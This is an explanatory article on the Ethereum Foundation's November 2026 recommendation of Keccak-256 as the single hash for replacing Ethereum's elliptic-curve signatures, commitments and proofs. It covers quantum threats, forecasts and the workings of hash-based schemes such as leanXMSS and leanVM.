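# The Ethereum Foundation's Choice of Keccak-256 for Security Against Quantum Computers and AI

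## Ethereum's present cryptography and what threatens it

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of accounts and programs that thousands of computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Its currency, ether (ETH), is the second-largest cryptocurrency by market value, after Bitcoin, and the network also carries dollar-backed tokens, tokenized bonds and lending markets. Control over nearly all of this depends on digital signatures that use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer would break. In November 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network but does not govern it, recommended building the replacement on a single hash function, Keccak-256.

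An Ethereum account is either a user's account, controlled by a secret key, or a contract, a program that holds assets and acts by its own code. To pay someone or run a contract, a user signs a transaction and sends it to the network. In each twelve-second slot, one validator can propose a block of transactions. A validator is a participant who has locked up at least 32 ETH as a deposit. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Quantum AI, the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford, reports about a million validators. They cast votes, called attestations, on which block is the right one. A block becomes final once validators holding two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. Validators who sign contradictory votes lose part of their deposit.

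Developers divide Ethereum into layers, each with its own elliptic-curve method. The execution layer runs transactions and contracts, and the consensus layer handles validators and their votes. The data layer carries blobs, which are 128-kibibyte packets of data posted mostly by rollups. Rollups are cheaper networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and use it as their authoritative record.

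### What the elliptic curves do

A signature scheme gives each user a secret private key and a linked public key that can be shared with anyone. The owner computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nobody should be able to produce a valid signature without the private key.

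Elliptic curves link the two keys. Points on such a curve can be "added" to give another point on it. The private key is a secret whole number $k$ of about 256 bits, and the public key is $Q = kG$, the sum of $k$ copies of a fixed public point $G$. Computing $Q$ from $k$ is nearly instant, because repeated doubling skips most of the additions. Recovering $k$ from $Q$ is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Cryptographers have long estimated that solving it on ordinary computers takes about $2^{128}$ steps for a well-chosen 256-bit curve, far more than anyone could run. Anyone who did recover $k$ could produce valid signatures as the owner.

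User accounts sign with ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, on a curve named secp256k1. A forger could empty an account, cast its votes in an organisation that governs itself on the blockchain, or use any administrative powers it has over contracts. Those powers may put the most value at risk. Babbush and colleagues find that, among the thousand richest accounts, those whose public keys are already visible hold about 20.5 million ETH. They also find roughly $200 billion in stablecoins and other tokenized assets under contracts whose administrators sign with ECDSA. A thief who stole an administrator's key might be able to create new tokens at will.

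Some accounts are more exposed to this than others. Project Eleven, a company that works on quantum security for blockchains, explains that an address is the last 20 bytes of a hash of the public key, so an account that has never signed anything in public has not revealed its key. The first transaction reveals it permanently. Ethereum users tend to keep one account for years, and an ordinary account cannot replace its key. In *Quantum Horizon*, Gershteyn and Alber (2026) estimate that 50 to 65% of all ether is in accounts that have already revealed their public keys.

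Validators use a different scheme, BLS (named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham), on the curve BLS12-381. Ethereum depends on being able to add many BLS signatures into one, which ECDSA doesn't allow. Validator $i$ has private key $x_i$ and public key $x_iG$, and signs a message $m$ by mapping it to a curve point $H(m)$ and publishing $x_iH(m)$. If thousands of validators sign the same message, their signatures add up to $(\sum x_i)H(m)$, a single point that takes up 96 bytes, and their public keys add up to $(\sum x_i)G$. An operation called a pairing, which only certain curves support, lets anyone check that both sums contain the same total $\sum x_i$ without revealing it. One check therefore verifies all the signatures together, and one extra bit per validator records who signed.

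Each Ethereum validator votes once every 32 slots, so a million validators produce about 30,000 votes per twelve-second slot. Sent separately at 96 bytes each, their signatures would take up almost 3 megabytes per slot, but Ethereum combines them into a few dozen signatures. The hash-based signatures proposed as a replacement take roughly 3,000 bytes each, according to the project's public guide, *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, and cannot be combined in this way. Without some other means of compression, the same votes would take up about 90 megabytes per slot. Much of the difficulty of moving away from elliptic curves comes from losing this ability to combine signatures.

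What a forger of BLS signatures could do depends on how many validators' keys the forger holds, and Babbush and colleagues set out the thresholds:

- With less than a third, the forger can make the victims appear to sign conflicting blocks, so that the network fines and ejects them.
- Above one third, the forger can stop blocks from becoming final.
- Above one half, the forger can control which chain the network follows and undo recent blocks.
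- Above two thirds, the forger can finalize contradictory histories, and no rule inside the protocol repairs that. People would have to agree on the last honest block and restart from it.

The Ethereum Foundation's *Post-Quantum Ethereum* predicts less severe harm, with stolen funds and impersonation but no rewriting of finalized history. That seems right for the first quantum computers. Babbush and colleagues calculate that an attacker with twenty fast machines would need more than nine months to derive the keys of two thirds of the validators. But their figure assumes that deposits are evenly spread. In practice, large pools manage many validators at once (the largest, Lido, has about a fifth of all staked ether), so an attacker who gained access to a pool's key management could go much faster.

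The data layer uses KZG commitments, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, which also use the BLS12-381 curve. A commitment is a short value that ties its publisher to a larger piece of data. KZG treats a blob as a polynomial and commits to it with one curve point. A short proof then shows that a fragment belongs to the committed blob, so validators can check a few random fragments instead of downloading the whole blob. Someone who could forge these proofs could pass off a blob as available when nobody can reconstruct it. This would stall the rollups that need the data and might let the forger demand a ransom, but it would not let the forger break the rules for transactions inside Ethereum's own blocks.

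KZG also has a weakness in its setup. Its public parameters come from a ceremony in which many people contributed random numbers and then destroyed them, and anyone who knew the combined secret could forge proofs. The published parameters determine that secret, so a quantum computer could recover it even if every participant destroyed their number. It would need to do this only once, and anyone with a copy of the secret could then forge proofs on an ordinary computer. Babbush and colleagues rightly contradict the project's public guide, which describes the setup as safe even against a later quantum computer so long as one participant was honest.

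### Hashes and SNARKs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Keccak-256, which Ethereum has used since its launch, always produces 256 bits. The output has no visible connection to the input. For example, the hash of the word "hello" begins 1c8aff95 in hexadecimal, and the hash of an empty input begins c5d24601.

A toy hash function that keeps only the last two digits of a number shows the two ways a hash can fail. Given the value 34, anyone can easily find an input that produces it, such as 734, which is called a preimage. Anyone can also find two inputs that produce the same value, such as 734 and 1,234, which are called a collision. Every hash function has collisions because there are more possible inputs than outputs, so the requirement is only that nobody can find one. For an ideal 256-bit hash, guessing takes about $2^{256}$ attempts to match a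 chosen value but only about $2^{128}$ to find any colliding pair, for the same reason that a room of 23 people has even odds of a shared birthday.

Ethereum already relies on hashes for its addresses and for the tree-shaped summaries of its records. A thief who could find preimages of addresses could make a key that controls somebody else's account. If an attacker could find collisions, two different sets of data could share one summary.

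A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that someone did a computation correctly, which others can check without repeating it. For example, after a rollup processes ten thousand payments, its operator posts the resulting balances to Ethereum with a SNARK, and a contract there checks the proof instead of redoing the payments. Some SNARKs also hide the underlying data, and privacy applications use these to show that a withdrawal is legitimate without revealing whose it is.

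Many SNARKs in use today rely on elliptic curves with pairings, often the curve BN254 (also called alt_bn128). If an attacker breaks the curve, they can forge a proof that false balances are correct and withdraw money that never existed. Other SNARKs, including STARKs, rely on hash functions, and rollups such as Starknet already use them.

### Why quantum computers threaten curves more than hashes

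The difference is that the points of the curve have a repeating structure. Adding $G$ to itself over and over runs through them in a fixed cycle, and combinations of $G$ and the public key $Q$ repeat in a pattern that depends on the private key. An ordinary computer has no efficient way to find this pattern, because it computes the points one at a time and they look random. A quantum computer can hold many inputs in combination and make their contributions interfere, as waves do, so that most possible readings cancel and the remaining ones carry information about the pattern. A little arithmetic then turns this information into the private key. Peter Shor published the method in 1994.

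Longer keys do not help much against quantum computers. Babbush and colleagues estimate that moving from a 256-bit curve to a 1,024-bit curve would multiply the running time of Shor's algorithm by about 64, and that the attack would need almost 5,000 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. On an ordinary computer, the same change would raise the work of the best general attack from $2^{128}$ steps to around $2^{512}$.

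A good hash function has no such cycle to find. The best known general quantum attack is Grover's algorithm, which only speeds up guessing. It needs about $\sqrt{N}$ attempts where an ordinary search needs $N$, so adding two bits to a hash's output doubles its work. Finding a preimage of a 256-bit hash takes $2^{128}$ attempts instead of $2^{256}$. For a 160-bit Ethereum address whose public key has never been revealed, the number falls from $2^{160}$ to $2^{80}$. This is the smallest security margin in the system, though Project Eleven still judges that much quantum work far out of reach.

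In practice, Grover's algorithm is weaker than its square-root speedup suggests. Every attempt means running the entire hash function on error-corrected quantum hardware, which is slow and expensive, and splitting the search among a hundred quantum computers makes it only ten times faster. These limits don't protect a hash function with a flaw in its design. The square-root argument applies only to guessing. Cryptanalysis, the study of how cryptographic designs can be broken, examines whether a particular function allows a better attack than guessing.

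### When such a machine might exist

Physical qubits are noisy, and engineers must combine hundreds or thousands of them to get one reliable logical qubit. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues estimated that Shor's algorithm could break a 256-bit curve with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates (the operations that set the running time), or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They estimated that this would require fewer than half a million physical qubits on superconducting hardware, nearly twenty times fewer than earlier estimates. Breaking one key would take about 20 minutes, or 9 to 12 if the machine did half the work in advance. That is too slow to intercept most Ethereum transactions before they enter a block, so the early danger is to keys that have long been public. BLS12-381 would need a somewhat larger machine, because its points have 381-bit coordinates.

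The team withheld its circuits and published a SNARK proof instead. The proof shows that a secret circuit of the stated size correctly performs the central step on nine thousand random test inputs, and it reveals nothing else about it. Readers no longer have to rely on the proof alone. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) notes that an independent, fully open construction with similar resource requirements followed in June.

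The proof covers the circuit but not the hardware assumptions, and estimates of the hardware required vary widely. Gershteyn and Alber cite a 2022 figure of about 317 million physical qubits to break the curve within an hour. IonQ, which builds quantum computers from trapped ions and has an interest in the answer, models a break in under 26 days with 20,000 qubits. Slower machines of a different design can need far fewer qubits, so these figures are not directly comparable. The best machines of mid-2026 had 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits by Gershteyn and Alber's count, and at most about a hundred logical ones.

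Forecasts of the date differ by decades. At the early end, the theorist Scott Aaronson reports that hardware experts now expect a code-breaking machine by around 2029, according to Ivezic's *Aaronson Warns* (2026). The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team says that most engineering roadmaps point to the early or middle 2030s. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, an essay from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in the field, calls such a machine highly unlikely in the 2020s and ambitious even within ten years. The essay predates the March estimate, but that estimate weakens its case less than one might expect, because the essay already assumed that the machine would need hundreds of thousands to millions of physical qubits. Its main objection was that nobody had kept more than a handful of logical qubits working through a long computation.

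Gershteyn and Alber combined expert surveys, which centre on 2038 to 2040, with their own model of hardware progress, which centres on about 2052. The combination gives roughly a one-in-six chance by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. They weighted the surveys and the model equally because they had no reason to favour either. The 2035 figure is uncertain, since other weights put it anywhere from 8 to 24%. Even an 8% chance is worrying for a network that holds hundreds of billions of dollars and needs years to change its signatures.

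Google aims to move its own systems to post-quantum cryptography (methods believed to resist quantum attack) by 2029, and the US standards institute NIST expects to deprecate ECDSA by 2030 and disallow it by 2035. These are migration deadlines, deliberately set early, not forecasts of when quantum computers will break current cryptography.

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and read it once a quantum computer arrives, but blockchain signatures don't carry this risk because they don't hide information. A signature made before quantum computers existed remains good evidence. Attackers can't forge signatures until they have such a machine, so owners who have moved to new keys by then lose nothing.

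### A danger that needs no new machine

The best method anyone had published for ordinary computers took $2^{128}$ steps. No one had proved that a faster method was impossible, and a mathematical advance could lower that figure. The resulting attack would run on existing hardware, so growth in qubit counts would give no warning of it, and it could spread as easily as any other software.

The stopgaps also differ, because larger curves offer little protection against a quantum computer but may hold for a while against a mathematical attack. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency issued guidance that accepted a 384-bit curve as an interim measure and told operators to look for systems that use smaller ones. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Matishak and Martin (2026), in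 *Feds*, point out that this claim does not appear in the guidance. The agencies involved see no immediate and widespread threat in the discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to them.

Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that on 6 December the Foundation warned that a cryptographic system used by privacy applications was vulnerable to today's computers. It urged users of one such application, Tornado Cash, to withdraw their funds. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, identifies the system's curve as BN254. The Foundation added that the blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. That is hard to reconcile with Valsorda's reading, since secp256k1 is also a 256-bit curve, and the public evidence does not settle which is right. EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) reports that Ethereum's co-founder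 Vitalik Buterin was less reassuring about the validators, saying that their curve, BLS12-381, was no longer in a "comfortable security range" and that a nation state might be able to break it.

The order of concern in these warnings is the reverse of the Foundation's ranking of quantum risks, which puts user accounts first and validators' keys fourth. For attacks run on today's computers, the first doubts have been about pairing-friendly curves, which are used for validators' votes, blob commitments and many of the SNARKs.

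## What the Foundation recommended in November 2026

The Ethereum Foundation published its choice of a basis for replacing the curves in two blog posts, twelve days before it told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds. In the first post, dated 23 November 2026, Kev Wedderburn made hardening the protocol the Foundation's highest priority. In the second, dated 24 November, the Foundation recommended Keccak-256 as the hash function for Ethereum's future cryptography. Both posts belong to an effort called PQAI (post-quantum and post-AI), which covers cryptography and software that should withstand both quantum and AI-assisted attacks.

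According to Cryptured's *Ethereum Foundation backs Keccak for post-quantum work* (2026), the first post summarizes the work on validators' signatures, user accounts and blob commitments. That work has produced early specifications and a first devnet, a small test network where developers try changes to the consensus layer.

The Foundation had been giving the subject higher priority all year. The Quantum Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Elevates Post-Quantum Security to Top Strategic Priority* (2026) reports that in January Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced a dedicated post-quantum team and called post-quantum security a top strategic priority. Drake's concern then was quantum computers, but by November the Foundation was also citing AI as a reason.

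Drake had already proposed in the Ethereum Foundation's *lean ethereum* (2025) that hash functions alone should support all three layers of the protocol. Hash-based signatures would replace BLS, hash-based commitments would replace KZG, and hash-based SNARKs on the execution layer would save validators from rerunning every transaction. The Foundation at first expected to use Poseidon, a hash designed to be efficient inside SNARKs. The November post kept the plan to use a single hash but replaced Poseidon with Keccak-256.

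### What the one hash would do

The Foundation wants the same hash function to serve signatures, commitments and proofs. A hash-based signature reveals secret values that anyone can hash and compare with the signer's public key. A hash-based commitment is the top hash in a tree of hashes built over the data. A hash-based SNARK commits to a record of a computation in the same way, then reveals a few randomly chosen parts for checking. Anyone who could find preimages or collisions at will could cheat in one or more of these systems, so their security depends heavily on the function's resistance to attack.

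In practice the "one hash" is a small family. Its members share a core called Keccak-f, a fixed way of scrambling 1,600 bits, and use it differently. Cryptured lists three:

- Keccak-256 does the ordinary hashing.
- SHAKE256, which can produce output of any length, generates pseudorandom bits and derives keys. This lets a signer store one short seed and expand it into the many secret values that hash-based signatures need.
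- Keccak-duplex handles what Cryptured calls proof-related transformations. This most likely refers to the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which a prover computes the checker's random questions by hashing everything sent so far, so that nobody has to be online to ask them.

The Foundation recommended the older Keccak-256 over SHA3-256, the version of Keccak that NIST adopted as a standard. Ethereum already uses Keccak-256, and the Foundation didn't want clients, the programs that run the network, to maintain two nearly identical functions. The two differ only in padding, the extra bits that fill out the end of the input, but this makes their outputs completely different.

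The post also covers hashing unrelated to elliptic curves. The consensus layer summarises its records by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value is left. Developers call this SSZ merkleisation, after the layer's data format. It currently uses SHA-256, and the Foundation recommends eventually moving it to Keccak. Going slowly makes sense because some staking contracts check facts about validators by recomputing part of this tree of hashes with SHA-256, and they would stop working if the tree changed before their owners replaced them. The contract that accepts validators' deposits also computes SHA-256, and nobody can edit its code.

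The recommendation fits user accounts less closely. The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum page describes a gradual, voluntary move for accounts. The plan includes a built-in function for the vector arithmetic used in lattice-based signatures, the main post-quantum alternative to hash-based ones. If that function stays in the plan, some users could sign with a lattice scheme even after the protocol itself settles on Keccak.

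### The candidates and the criteria

*Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) lists Keccak-256, SHA-256, BLAKE2, BLAKE3 and Poseidon as the five candidates, with Poseidon and its successor, Poseidon2, counted as one. The Foundation judged them on their record of public cryptanalysis, their security margin, how fast a SNARK can prove them, and whether Ethereum already uses them.

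The first two criteria depend on each other. A hash function repeats a mixing step many times, and each repetition is a round. Analysts usually attack versions with fewer rounds. If a function has twenty rounds and the best published attack reaches eight, its security margin is twelve. This margin is informative only if capable people have tried to reduce it, since a new function may have a wide margin only because hardly anyone has attacked it. The Foundation therefore asked for the largest public body of cryptanalysis together with a margin so wide "that breaking the hash would require completely new cryptanalysis", as Danga quotes the post. BLAKE3 did poorly on both criteria, with few published attempts to break it and only seven rounds.

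Reusing a hash that Ethereum already depends on is partly a matter of convenience, since every execution client already has a tested implementation of Keccak-256. Choosing BLAKE3, Poseidon or BLAKE2 would have given the protocol a third general-purpose hash, after Keccak and SHA-256, although execution clients already contain BLAKE2's core function because contracts can call it. Reuse doesn't favor Keccak over SHA-256 in general, since Ethereum relies on both. But Keccak has an advantage on the execution layer, where any SNARK of a block must prove a great many Keccak hashes anyway, at least until developers change how that layer stores its records.

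If Keccak does every job, one mathematical discovery could break signatures, commitments and proofs together. Giving each job its own hash would not help much, because an attacker who broke the signatures' hash could still forge votes, and one who broke the commitments' hash could still deceive the rollups. Ethereum would then have more functions that must not fail. A second hash adds real protection only where an attacker has to break both, and then every computer on the network has to compute both and every SNARK has to prove both. Ethereum's addresses and records already depend on Keccak, so its failure would cause serious trouble whatever hash the new signatures used. Choosing Keccak for the new work makes a failure more damaging but doesn't add another function that could fail.

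### Why security came to outweigh speed

Speed mattered so much at first because of the validators' votes. To replace BLS's combined signatures, the Foundation plans to use leanVM, a minimal proving system that turns many hash-based signatures into one SNARK. Checking a single hash-based signature takes roughly one or two hundred hashes, and leanVM has to prove every one. Proving a hash takes far more computation than calculating it, especially for functions like Keccak that were designed for ordinary processors. If the proofs took too long, the votes would arrive late and blocks would not become final on time.

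Danga reports that leanVM can now prove more than 500,000 Keccak-f operations a second on the Foundation's target hardware. That is six million per twelve-second slot, or 200 for each of the roughly 30,000 votes. Buterin had estimated that a post-quantum Ethereum would need about 200,000 hashes a second. Keccak is fast enough by either measure, though 200 operations per vote leaves little room. Combining the proofs adds work, and the votes have to be ready well before the slot ends, but many machines can share the job. The 500,000 figure comes from the Foundation itself, and the full system has not yet run on the live network.

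BLAKE3 is faster to prove, at about 2.2 million operations a second on a machine with 16 virtual processors. But once the votes can be compressed in time, a faster hash mostly saves money. Developers can also make up for a slow hash later with better software or more machines, but if the hash were broken, they would have to choose a new function, get every client team to implement it and move every validator and account to new keys, possibly while somebody was already forging signatures. The Foundation wants the hash to protect Ethereum for decades. Provers will almost certainly get faster in that time, but nobody can promise that a lightly studied function will still look safe.

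Still, the extra speed has some value beyond saving money. Proofs that take less computation can be produced on smaller machines, and Ethereum's developers want ordinary participants to be able to produce them, not just a few large operators. Choosing Keccak makes that somewhat harder. If the real workload turns out to be much heavier than estimated, there will again be a case for a faster hash.

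### What has not changed

The live network has not changed since the posts. Accounts, validators and blobs still rely on elliptic curves, and the consensus layer still hashes with SHA-256. Cryptured stresses that the recommendation is a design direction and gives Ethereum no network-wide protection against quantum computers. Ether owners have nothing to install, and moving coins to a new ordinary address would not give them a post-quantum signature.

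Later reports describe the same position. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) still called the replacement of ECDSA, BLS and KZG a proposed upgrade. A day later, Baird's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026) described developers as outlining timelines and testing signatures. The Foundation has an internal deadline of 2029 for making validators, accounts and blob commitments quantum-resistant, but the network has not committed to it.

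A change to Ethereum's rules normally begins as an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, a public document that specifies the change precisely enough for programmers to implement it. Core developers, who write and maintain the clients, discuss proposals in open calls and decide which ones to include in the next upgrade. Several independent teams then add the change to their software and test it together. The people who run the network's computers install the new versions, which switch to the new rules at an agreed time. Nobody can force them to upgrade, and when Ethereum changed its records in 2016 to undo a large theft, a minority refused the new software and kept using the old chain, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

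Replacing the cryptography would take several rounds of this process. For accounts alone, the Ethereum Foundation's roadmap has three stages: support for checking post-quantum signatures, then transactions that use them, then a way to compress the signatures. The roadmap places the first and last stages in different upgrades.

### Who speaks for whom

The Foundation has more influence over these decisions than anyone else, though it cannot make them alone. It pays for much of the research and has long funded Geth, the most widely used execution client. But core developers sometimes reject work it has supported. In April 2025 they dropped a large redesign of Ethereum's contract format from an upgrade it was already scheduled for, even though a Foundation team had spent years developing the redesign.

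The Foundation's Protocol cluster, a group of teams that includes the post-quantum team, is responsible for the protocol. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026), published in September, set out commitments that govern the cluster's work through 2029 and what those commitments require of upcoming upgrades. They bind the Foundation's staff but not the outside client teams, whose agreement an upgrade also needs.

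Not every post on the Foundation's blog represents the view of the whole organisation. Some earlier posts by its research teams open with a notice that they are one team's proposal and may not reflect a consensus. The Foundation presented the November recommendation as its own choice of hash, so it carries more weight than a researcher's personal essay or Drake's and Buterin's remarks on social media. Buterin's February 2026 roadmap has nevertheless shaped the official plans. The list of four vulnerable areas on *quantum resistance*, a page on Ethereum's public website, comes from that roadmap.

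Ethlabs, a separate organisation that also works on Ethereum's protocol, uses the same PQAI label as the Foundation. Its proposal, pqai27, would make post-quantum and post-AI security Ethereum's top priority for 2027. EconoTimes' *Monnot Says Ethlabs Sets pqai27 as Top 2027 Priority* (2026) reports that, about ten days before the Foundation's posts, the researcher Barnabé Monnot described this as Ethlabs' position and said that those involved had not agreed to make it a priority for the network. The posts brought the Foundation's stated priorities close to those of Ethlabs, but the agreement that Monnot said was missing also depends on the core developers.

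## How hashes can replace elliptic curves in Ethereum

Signatures built only from hashes are older than elliptic-curve cryptography. Ralph Merkle described the basic design in his 1979 doctoral thesis, and the schemes Ethereum's researchers now propose follow it. These signatures are large, and the simplest kind becomes unsafe if its owner signs twice with the same key, so most systems used elliptic curves while the curves looked secure.

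### Signing with chains of hashes

Suppose Alice picks a random secret $s$ and publishes its hash, $H(s)$. If she later reveals $s$, anyone can hash it and check that it matches. Nobody else could have sent $s$ without finding a preimage of $H(s)$, so revealing it works as a single signal from Alice, such as "yes". To sign a longer message, she must reveal something that depends on the message.

A chain of hashes makes this possible. Alice hashes $s$ three times and publishes the result, $H^3(s)$, where the exponent is the number of hashes. To sign the number 1, she reveals $H(s)$. A checker hashes that value twice more and compares the result with the published value. To sign 0, she reveals $s$ itself, and the checker hashes it three times.

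A single chain is not safe, because anyone who sees $H(s)$ can hash it once to get $H^2(s)$, which is Alice's signature on the number 2. Forgers can always move up a chain this way, but they can't move down without finding a preimage.

Winternitz signatures, the classic scheme of this kind, add a checksum that falls as the message digits rise. Suppose the digits are 2 and 1, and Alice has a three-step chain for each. She uses a third chain, with six steps, to sign the total number of steps left on the other two, $(3-2)+(3-1)=3$. Her signature is $H^2(s_1)$, $H(s_2)$ and $H^3(s_3)$. A forger who wants to change the second digit from 1 to 2 can hash $H(s_2)$ once, but the checksum then drops to 2, so the forger would also have to work back from $H^3(s_3)$ to $H^2(s_3)$. Any other message has a lower digit or, if no digit is lower, a lower checksum, so forging its signature requires reversing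 at least one chain.

The scheme proposed for Ethereum omits the extra chain and accepts only digits that add up to a fixed total. If the total is 3, the valid pairs are (0,3), (1,2), (2,1) and (3,0), so raising one digit requires lowering the other. Alice hashes her message together with a random number, reads the digits off the result, and tries new random numbers until the digits add up to 3. Four of the 16 possible pairs qualify, so she needs four tries on average. She includes the random number in the signature so that the checker can repeat the calculation.

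Drake, Khovratovich and colleagues compared the two methods in *Hash-Based Multi-Signatures for Post-Quantum Ethereum* (2025). The fixed total makes signing slower because of retries, but checking is faster and always takes the same number of hashes. A higher total makes checking faster still, since the signer stops nearer the end of each chain. This suits Ethereum, where a validator signs each vote once but a SNARK must prove every hash the checker computes.

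They also varied the length of the chains. Longer chains can each carry more of the message, so the signature needs fewer of them, but the checker has further to walk. For keys that can sign about a million times, using SHA-3 and a total 10% above the average, they found:

| Message bits per chain | Steps per chain | Signature size | Data the checker hashes (32-byte words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.03 KiB | 266 |
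| 2 | 3 | 2.36 KiB | 270 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.44 KiB | 482 |
| 8 | 255 | 1.06 KiB | 3,618 |

Going from one bit to two saves a good deal of space with almost no extra hashing, while going from four to eight saves little space and requires more than seven times as much hashing.

### Joining many one-time keys in a tree

A set of chains can safely sign only one message. Merkle's tree lets one public key stand for many sets. Suppose Alice makes four sets of chains and hashes the ends of each set together, which gives four values, or leaves, $L_0$ to $L_3$. She then hashes them in pairs:

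$$A = H(L_0, L_1), \qquad B = H(L_2, L_3), \qquad R = H(A, B)$$

The root $R$ is her public key. To sign with the third set, she sends its one-time signature, $L_3$ and $A$. The checker completes the chains and hashes their ends to get $L_2$, combines $L_2$ with $L_3$ to get $B$, then combines $A$ with $B$ and checks whether the result is $R$. A forger who invented a new set of chains would have to find values that hash to the same root.

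Alice needs two extra hash values for a tree with four leaves. Doubling the number of leaves adds one more, so a tree with $2^{32}$ leaves needs only 32. This construction is the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme, or XMSS. XMSS is stateful because the signer has to keep track of which leaves are used up.

### leanXMSS for validators

*Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* (Coratger, Wambsgans et al., 2026) describes leanXMSS, the version of XMSS proposed for Ethereum's validators. A key has one leaf for each of the next $2^{32}$ slots, enough for 1,632 years. The public key is 52 bytes, compared with 48 for BLS. It consists of a 32-byte root and a 20-byte random value that goes into every hash, so that an attacker cannot attack many validators' keys at once.

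The signature takes 3,112 bytes, compared with 96 for a BLS signature. Nearly all of this is one 32-byte value from each of 64 chains, plus the 1,024-byte path through the tree. The same researchers' current settings use only 46 chains, which would reduce the total to 2,536 bytes. *EIP-8292*, a draft specification by Shukla, Singh and colleagues (2026), gives about 1.17 KiB for the version that leanVM now uses. The familiar figure of 3,000 bytes is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a settled size, though even the smallest version is more than twelve times as large as a BLS signature.

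With 46 chains, each message becomes 46 numbers from 0 to 7 that must add up to 200. Random numbers in this range would add up to 161 on average, and only about one attempt in 900 gives exactly 200, but hashing is so fast that the retries barely slow the signer. The high total leaves the checker only $46 \times 7 - 200 = 122$ chain steps to compute. Drake, Khovratovich and colleagues (2025) had described the encoding behind these settings in a separate technical note, as a better compromise between signature size and hashing.

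Making a key takes far more computation than signing with it. The validator's owner has to compute all 46 chains for every leaf, a total of about 1.4 trillion hashes. Coratger and colleagues expect this to take hours on a machine with 8 to 16 cores. The owner only has to keep a 32-byte seed secret, because the software derives everything else from it. Signing also uses a few megabytes of stored tree data, which is harmless if it leaks.

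Drake and colleagues aim for 128 bits of security against ordinary computers and 64 bits against quantum ones. Breaking 64 bits would still take a long time, because extra machines do little to speed up Grover's algorithm and most of its $2^{64}$ steps would have to run one after another. A quantum computer that could evaluate the hash a billion times a second would need almost 600 years to finish them.

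Ethereum also uses BLS signatures to generate random numbers, a job for which leanXMSS is unsuited. For a given key and message there is exactly one valid BLS signature, so Ethereum can have a block's proposer sign a fixed value and use the result as a random number that the proposer did not choose. A leanXMSS signer picks a new random number for every signature, so a proposer could keep signing until the result was favorable. In an August 2026 thread on ethresear.ch, Ethereum's research forum, researchers proposed a separate post-quantum function for this purpose.

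### Why a validator must not sign twice with one leaf

In the example with a total of 3, suppose Alice signs (0,3) and later uses the same chains to sign (3,0). The first signature reveals $s_1$ and the second reveals $s_2$. Anyone who has both can also sign (1,2) and (2,1). With 46 chains, two signatures would rarely reveal every secret, but they would still let a forger sign messages the validator never approved.

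leanXMSS reduces this danger by giving each slot its own leaf. Ethereum already penalises validators who sign conflicting votes for the same slot, so validator software keeps a database of past votes and refuses to sign a second one. Shukla, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *EIP-8310*, a draft standard for storing the new keys, would make this database decide whether a leaf is still free. The software would have to save the slot number to disk before it released the signature. If it did this the other way round, a crash between the two steps could make it forget the signature and use the leaf again.

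Copying a key to a second machine, or restoring a week-old backup after a disk fails, does no harm to a BLS key. With a leanXMSS key, either would be dangerous because the software may no longer have an accurate record of which leaves it has used. The draft therefore treats the key and its signing history as inseparable, and forbids software from signing with a key that lacks its history.

The draft's description of reuse as "key-destroying" seems too strong for votes, because the revealed values belong to one leaf and the network should accept that leaf only for its own slot. Coratger and colleagues describe the damage more narrowly, as forgery with the reused leaf. The stronger warning applies to signatures that aren't tied to a slot, such as bids from companies that build blocks for validators. For these, the signer has to use a counter to choose the leaf, and a forger might be able to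 use a leaked leaf for a long time.

### One proof for thousands of votes

Ethereum cannot add hash-based signatures together as it does BLS signatures, and about 90 megabytes of separate signatures per slot is far too much to send. Coratger and colleagues put the figure above 3 GiB, but they assume a million validators vote at once. The plan is to send a SNARK showing that somebody has checked the signatures.

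leanVM is a simulated computer with a very small set of instructions, designed so that whoever runs a program on it can also prove that the program ran correctly. For validators' votes, the program is the signature check described above. It receives the message, a list of public keys and the signatures, completes every chain, climbs every tree and compares the roots. A successful proof shows that valid signatures exist for exactly those keys, and nobody needs to send the signatures any further. As with BLS, a list of one bit per validator shows whom to reward or penalise.

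To make the proof, the prover first writes each step of the computation in a large table. Checking a few random entries could easily miss a single false one, so the prover treats columns of the table as polynomials and calculates their values at many additional points. For example, exactly one polynomial of degree three or less passes through a column of four entries, and two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than three points. If the prover extends the column to 16 values, changing one of the original entries therefore changes at least 13 of the 16.

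The prover then builds a Merkle tree over the extended values and publishes its root, after which it can't change the values without finding a hash collision. Hashing the root selects positions the prover can't predict in advance, and the prover reveals the values there along with their paths through the tree. In the small example, a check at one random position misses a false entry with a probability of at most 3/16, and checks at ten independent positions all miss it less than once in ten million times. The checks in leanVM are more complicated because the checker must confirm, without seeing the whole table, that the values come from some low-degree polynomial and obey the rules of the computation. But the extension and random sampling work on the same principle, and the only cryptographic tool they need is a hash function.

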